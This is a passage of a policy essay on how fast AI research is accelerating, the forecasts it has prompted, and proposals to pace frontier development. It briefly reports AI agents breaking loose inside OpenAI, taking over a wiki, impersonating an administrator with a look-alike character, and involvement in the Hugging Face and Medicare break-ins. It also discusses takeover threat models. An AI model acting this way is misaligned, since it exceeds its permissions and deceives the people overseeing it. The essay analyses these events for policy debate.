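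Options can also expire while a government is still preparing. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep its long-term choices open, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy avoids the hardest political fight, but it lets AI developers' pace determine how long the government has to train inspectors and build monitoring systems.

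## How fast the stakes are rising

Altman's argument depends on people having enough time to learn from AI, agree on what they want and write rules before they can no longer correct mistakes.

Suppose a country needs two years to learn how AI affects it, one to reach agreement and three to pass and enforce a law, which is faster than the EU managed with its AI Act. At AI's current pace of progress, mistakes will become permanent in eight years. The country needs six, so it finishes with two years to spare.

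Now suppose the pace doubles every year. In t years, AI makes as much progress as it would have made at today's pace in

(2^t − 1)/ln 2

years. This equals 8 when t is about 2.7. By then the country has finished learning but is still arguing about what it wants.

The country could be late even if the pace doesn't keep doubling. If progress speeds up once, by a third, and stays at that speed, the eight years shrink to six, and any further increase makes the country late.

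AI might also speed up the country's work, for example by analyzing test results, surveying citizens and drafting laws. If all three steps sped up as much as AI development, they would take about 2.4 years and the country would again finish in time. But AI cannot shorten some of the waiting. A decline in pupils' writing takes years to appear, and elections come at fixed intervals. If such waiting takes up three of the six years, the country will be late however quickly it does the rest.

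The deadline also differs between harms, so society can have enough time for some decisions and too little for others. A late rule on AI in exams means some pupils lose part of their education, while a late rule on models that can help design a virus might come after an outbreak.

### What counts as a slow takeoff

People use the word "slow" for very different speeds, so a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee enough time. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

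In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore involve far faster world growth than any in living memory. Its four years of warning would also be shorter than the five years and three months between the EU's proposal of its AI Act and the start of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

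Christiano reasoned that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build an AI slightly weaker than AGI first, and he expected that system to already transform the economy and military power. A slow takeoff in this sense gives people more warning, but very large effects also begin earlier.

Economic statistics might give little of this warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and triples every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total growth would be 5% in the first year, 9% in the second, 19% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Although the AI part would have grown at the same rate throughout, total growth in the first year would have looked like no more than a good year for the economy.

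The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still terrifying.

### A century in a decade

Faster research could also bring many decisions in quick succession. In Forethought's 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The decisions they expect, many of them hard to reverse, include how to control new weapons of mass destruction, who may claim resources in space and what people owe to digital beings.

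MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human decisions would not speed up along with the research. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. If a century of technological change took a decade, they would have to respond within about 16 months to act at the same stage of a technology's development. The same ministers and experts would often have to deal with other new technologies in those months.

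### Measurements of the pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched that record.

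METR also looked at unreleased models. Its staff spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence in detail.

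The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that the pace had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

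These differences can determine whether the timing condition is met. If the eight years in the invented example assumed the earlier pace, a lasting increase to 1.3 times that pace would leave about 6.2 years, just enough for the country's six years of work. An increase to 1.9 times would leave about 4.2 years, which is not enough.

There are several reasons for caution. Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) doubts how well the evidence applies to more complex work, because most of it comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that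 Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but the public cannot check its reasons. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

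AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Doubling the pace through better methods alone therefore requires more than doubling their contribution, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, better methods must contribute three to raise the total from two to four.

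Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumes, as a simplification, that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling progress in methods therefore takes nine times as much research labor, or four times as much if progress only has to double. As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labor to keep the same pace, so Cotra suggests AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

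Anthropic's published figures also suggest that AI is doing more of the company's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Another of the notes supports Anthropic's caution, finding that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the code by recent AI agents that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark.

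METR also measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a person five hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, but it could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 because the test had too few long tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's revised test raised the estimated growth in task length from a factor of about 3.3 a year to about 10.

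Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called it plausible that Anthropic had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. People who relied on the August public statement would have believed they had more time than Anthropic's own figures suggested.

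### Forecasts

METR's report led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, focuses on a superhuman AI researcher, defined roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expects AI to progress fastest, had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the team's forecasters now consider 2027 likely, unless developers deliberately slow down.

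Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave a forecast of July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. The full model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, gave February 2027. None of these methods is reliable on its own, and most depend on the same few data points from one company.

Patel changed his mind too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Three days later, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave his own warning, speaking as a private citizen although he had recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he saw a 50% chance of disaster if companies pressed ahead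 as fast as they could.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil told Kokotajlo that he expects slower progress. For 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any game on the gaming platform Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Mowshowitz stresses in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that forecasters are often giving dates for different events.

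| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 13 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | November 16 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
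| Mowshowitz | November 18 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 27 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 27 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

A society that needed six years to learn would have more than enough time if mistakes became permanent in 2040, but it would barely have begun if they became permanent in 2027. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance before 2029 is high enough to require a plan.

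Several of the early forecasts rely heavily on METR's report, so they are not independent. They can also change quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their forecasts had barely moved. By November, they thought AI was accelerating research as much as their scenario had predicted for five months later. Another surprise could move the dates in either direction.

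Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that faster research will lead to superintelligence. Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large experiments. This would make it much easier to try out ideas, but Lambert doesn't think the resulting models would be very different in nature. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That finding counts against an early slowdown, but it doesn't show what kind of AI the acceleration will produce.

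### Why the effects could still be slow

AI research could speed up a great deal without society changing as quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, as those of electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and firms to use the products, each of which has its own speed limits.

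Turning a method into a product can take much longer than inventing it. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but they needed more than two decades because they had to keep each round safe. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on doctors spotting the infection first.

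People and firms also take time to change how they work. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first central power station opened. To benefit, they had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganize the work and train people differently.

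Benchmarks are a poor guide to these later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or organizations, which society will not let AI developers run without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their conclusion would hold however fast AI methods improved. METR measured how fast one company improves its models, not how fast hospitals or courts change, so its findings don't refute that conclusion.

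Their argument is strongest for harms that grow with use. If an AI system can replace accountants but firms need 15 years to reorganize around it, a government has much of that time to change taxes and benefits. The delay may be less helpful if firms skip several generations of models. A company that first adopts AI in 2030 will start with much newer models than the chatbots of 2023, so its staff may face a large change all at once after years of little apparent change.

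In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks.

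Patel concedes part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. He thinks AI research may be an exception, because researchers can check many of its results automatically. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research without persuading hospitals, courts or schools to change first.

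### Whether danger depends on diffusion

The two sides can therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree about how much time society has. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, so institutions that slow adoption also slow the danger. Christiano and the AI Futures Project think a catastrophe could begin inside a few companies, where those institutions have little influence.

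The incidents of 2026 show that AI can cause harm before it is widely used. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. One of their accounts used an administrator's name with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Slow adoption by the public would not have prevented this or the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents. The damage in these cases was limited, and none of the agents came close to overpowering its developer or a government.

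How fast the stakes rise depends largely on whether an AI system can become hard to control without long experience of the outside world. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could become so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that practical skills often require slow and costly interaction with the world. Learning to break into computers may require little such interaction, since an AI can practice on copies of real software. Learning to run an economy or win a war would probably require much more.

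Neither side can rely on economic growth to settle the disagreement in time. People could lose the ability to correct mistakes before AI has much effect on output if Christiano is right, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for years of rapid benchmark gains without a comparable increase in danger. A better test would be whether agents trained mainly in simulation can carry out long, open-ended tasks against human opposition, but if today's agents failed it, that would not show what next year's could do.

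### Whether the stakes are still low

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of stakes that have already risen. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*.

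The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. Good security would have prevented nearly all of them. So organizations can still learn from these attacks and improve their defenses, as Altman hoped, though a hospital may not be able to undo the harm if its computers fail during an operation.

Some of the damage could be permanent even after the computers are working again. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early December, US security agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agencies were responding to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Replacing encryption does not protect data that someone has already copied. An attacker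 could store encrypted medical records today and read them once the old encryption can be broken.

The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Access to the models did not significantly change how many participants completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that good instructions alone do not make someone skilled at laboratory work. But the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so we can infer little from it about how much newer models could help a trained biologist.

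Anthropic sets one threshold for known biological or chemical weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats that model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden increase in ability. Society might learn something useful from a failed attempt to make a weapon, but a successful attempt could start an epidemic before anyone had agreed on a rule.

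The risk from automated AI research also appeared low in the summer of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare, but METR published its view almost four months later.

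## Whether the period of low stakes can be lengthened

If AI moves too fast for society to learn, agree and make rules in time, people can slow AI down or help society adapt faster. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that OpenAI's own reasoning called for slowing down. He wrote that a company committed to gradual release would put out one AI system, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought OpenAI was gradual only in that it didn't do all its research in secret and release the result at once.

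Alexander also argued that even harmless chatbots shorten the time left to prepare for superintelligence. In 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but the direction of the change worried him.

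### Three arguments for moving fast early

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, but he reconstructed three arguments from debates he had heard. According to each, moving fast early can provide extra time later, when time is more valuable.

One argument is that careful developers should hurry now and slow down later. Suppose they are two years ahead of careless ones. They can slow down by two years in total without falling behind, and they would learn more by doing so just before AI becomes dangerous than by studying early chatbots. Alexander replied that leads don't last. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months.

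Later events support him. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2's record on the Epoch index within the month. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. After years of racing, the leader has only a few months' lead to use.

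The other half of the argument, that time is more useful later, has held up better. Amodei thinks there was little to learn about alignment from the models of 2023, and newer models can also do some of the research. The blog Noahpinion describes a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. But the researchers Alexander spoke to in 2023 already had plenty of work to do on existing systems, so extra time then would still have been useful.

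Another argument is that early research makes later progress slower and easier to see, because it leaves less spare computing power for a sudden jump. Altman made a version of this argument in a footnote to the 2023 essay. Once researchers have found the best methods, further progress requires bigger computers, which take years to build and are hard to hide. If researchers hold back, computers will keep improving anyway, and an AI slightly smarter than people could then find those methods and become far more capable on machines that already exist.

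So far, later growth has been faster, and METR was confident that computing power did not explain the acceleration it found at Anthropic. The argument could still be right, because a large unused stock of computing power might have produced an even sharper jump. Computing power also remains a limit, and Pachocki observes that progress in methods tends to follow access to it.

But the argument leaves out a second use for computers. A company can use the same computers to train models and then to run those models as researchers. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. People still chose the research priorities,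 and agents needed help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed. Even so, computers bought during the early rush now help speed up the later stages that they were supposed to slow down.

The last argument is that society needs an early warning. People laughed when Bing's chatbot threatened users, but Alexander imagined that a stronger AI would eventually do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and that governments would then respond. It would be much better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, and moving fast early might lengthen that interval.

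The alarm came in the summer of 2026, and it took less to set it off than Alexander expected. Nobody died in the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, but they helped bring about the White House Accord, Australia's planned regulator and calls by the heads of two leading companies for a slowdown. However, the public heard the alarm late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) points out that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and that outsiders learned only in August how serious the July incident had been. Whether the alarm came too late depends on which forecasts are right, since governments may have about a year to respond or more than a decade.

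Alexander's broader objection was that all three arguments need many people to behave well later. Companies would have to spend their lead on safety when it was most valuable to them, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis. He noted that OpenAI had made a promise of this kind in its charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander called the promise a great start and asked who would decide when the condition was met. Pachocki's 2026 essay calls for voluntary slowdowns but doesn't mention the promise.

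### The proposals to pace AI

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explained how pacing differs from a pause in a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn it off.

In *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki describes two ways to keep people in control as AI takes over more AI research. Developers can steer the research toward better alignment and monitoring, or they can coordinate to slow down until they trust those safeguards. Pachocki wants both. He would turn the companies' voluntary safety policies into standards they must meet to continue development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime, and writes that OpenAI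 will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

The essay also shows that developers have some choice about which abilities grow fastest. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on it, but the company prioritizes automating AI research, including alignment research. It could in principle put mathematics first, and society would then get useful AI without speeding up AI progress as much. Pachocki defends the current priority by arguing that alignment has usually advanced together with general ability. For example, developers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing.

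*我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, argues that under this plan Pachocki would use an AI he doesn't understand to solve the problem of not understanding AI. It adds that if someone says he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, only the first will happen. The criticism of the method overlooks that people can often check a result without understanding how the AI found it. The criticism of the incentives is harder to answer, because OpenAI had shipped GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared.

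Amodei published his first essay on pacing later that month and proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

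On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
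5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the government could block internal use as well as public release, states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with the law could still be sued.

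Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if needed.

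Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the six-week pause delayed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the delay with the company's earlier schedule.

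Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. As with Mythos, this may prevent misuse, but it leaves the public further behind Anthropic unless the company also limits its own use of the models. Patel's proposed 90 days of public availability would keep the public from falling further behind.

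### How much time a waiting period buys

During a waiting period, a company continues its research with its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses only 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. The delay is therefore small while AI contributes little to research, and it grows as AI contributes more. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

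Two groups estimated the total effect.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

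The figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Both used models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

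These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because the 14-day wait produces 2.6 days of delay per day, which suggests that the benefit per day shrinks as the wait grows.

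The six-week delay in pretraining gains even less time, two or three days by Lifland's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He still welcomes the 14-day wait as practice. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In September he had compared AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and that the driver needs to stop.

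Slowing the growth of AI capabilities only postpones the danger unless safeguards improve in the meantime. To conclude that pacing had worked, evaluators would need to see Anthropic's scores on capability tests rise more slowly than their recent 29 points a year and its safeguards get better. They could check, for instance, whether hired attackers still managed to steal model weights and whether new models still broke into systems during tests.

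### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his company, Anthropic, should not shape its own regulation. Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

Karpf mainly objects to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks AI evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people invested in the company's success.

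The record so far is mixed. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, so access did not stop the evaluators from speaking out. But METR could not overrule Anthropic when the company removed evidence from its report.

In his second essay, published after Karpf's criticism, Amodei addresses part of it by calling for compulsory tests and a government able to block models, but he doesn't say enough about money and careers. A legislature could fund evaluators through a levy on all frontier companies and bar evaluators from joining a company they had recently examined. One sign that such a system worked would be that an evaluator delayed a profitable model against its developer's wishes and still had access the next month.

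Someone must also decide what counts as safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes about this. He would still let the government block models, because he trusts it more than companies to weigh the public's interests. But for now he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than they could judge a safety argument, though companies would have a reason to report research use as serving customers.

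### Rivals and a deal with China

The American lead over China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, the United States can stay ahead after a four-month delay, which a 60-day wait might produce, but not after the one or two years that Amodei hopes for, unless China slows down too.

Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking cooperation on safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

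Lifland thinks this is not enough. He believes that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, even with AI helping on safety research, and that only an international agreement can provide that much time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

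Pausing first and then negotiating is less reckless than it may sound, because the United States would use up only part of its lead before learning whether a deal was possible. But China could negotiate slowly while its companies caught up, so the United States would need to decide beforehand how many months to allow for the talks.

The Huxiu commentary shows how hard the talks could be. It argues that for the country behind, slowing down means never catching up, and that audits and mandatory standards would entrench the leaders' position in law. It advises China to keep its own pace and treat safety as an ability to develop rather than a reason to slow down. This is one commentary, not government policy, but its argument would apply to any deal that froze the current ranking. A deal might have to let China catch up to an agreed level or share the benefits of AI with it.

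The two governments have taken a small step. In a footnote, Amodei welcomed the White House's work in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could reduce the risk that one country mistakes a runaway agent for an attack. It would lengthen the period of low stakes only if it led to limits that each country could verify, for example by inspecting the other's data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 but did not sign a treaty limiting their nuclear missiles until 1972.

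Companies within one country face the same problem. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic moved fast but only 60% of the time if a competitor did. Anthropic would then lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone, even though a slowdown by everyone might be best. But every company can think of itself as the careful one. Someone quoted by Scientific American doubted that even American companies would agree, saying that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf, but that response doesn't commit him to anything. A law that binds every company would remove much of the domestic problem.

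### The case against slowing down

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause could end AI progress for a very long time. On this account, AI advances quickly because investment keeps growing, and investment depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors, and progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. The essay regards never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because people would go on dying of causes that it might have cured.

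The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against pacing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei had been calling for slower progress for two months when Anthropic went public in November, and investors still bought $81 billion of its shares. They may have assumed that any slowdown would be slight, so the sale doesn't show how they would react to a halt of several years.

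Delaying AI's benefits would do serious harm even if progress continued. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of less than 1% of the people now alive. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. Someone who thinks the risk is far below 1%, or that the extra year would achieve nothing, should therefore oppose the delay. The loss would be much larger if work never resumed after a pause.

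Pachocki considers defense the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he sees a "narrow window" in which to secure critical systems with the best models available. If criminals or hostile governments continue while careful developers stop, defenders may end up with weaker tools than attackers. This is a better reason to give defenders early access to strong models than to build the next generation quickly, because the organizations that repair software already have more reported flaws than they can fix.

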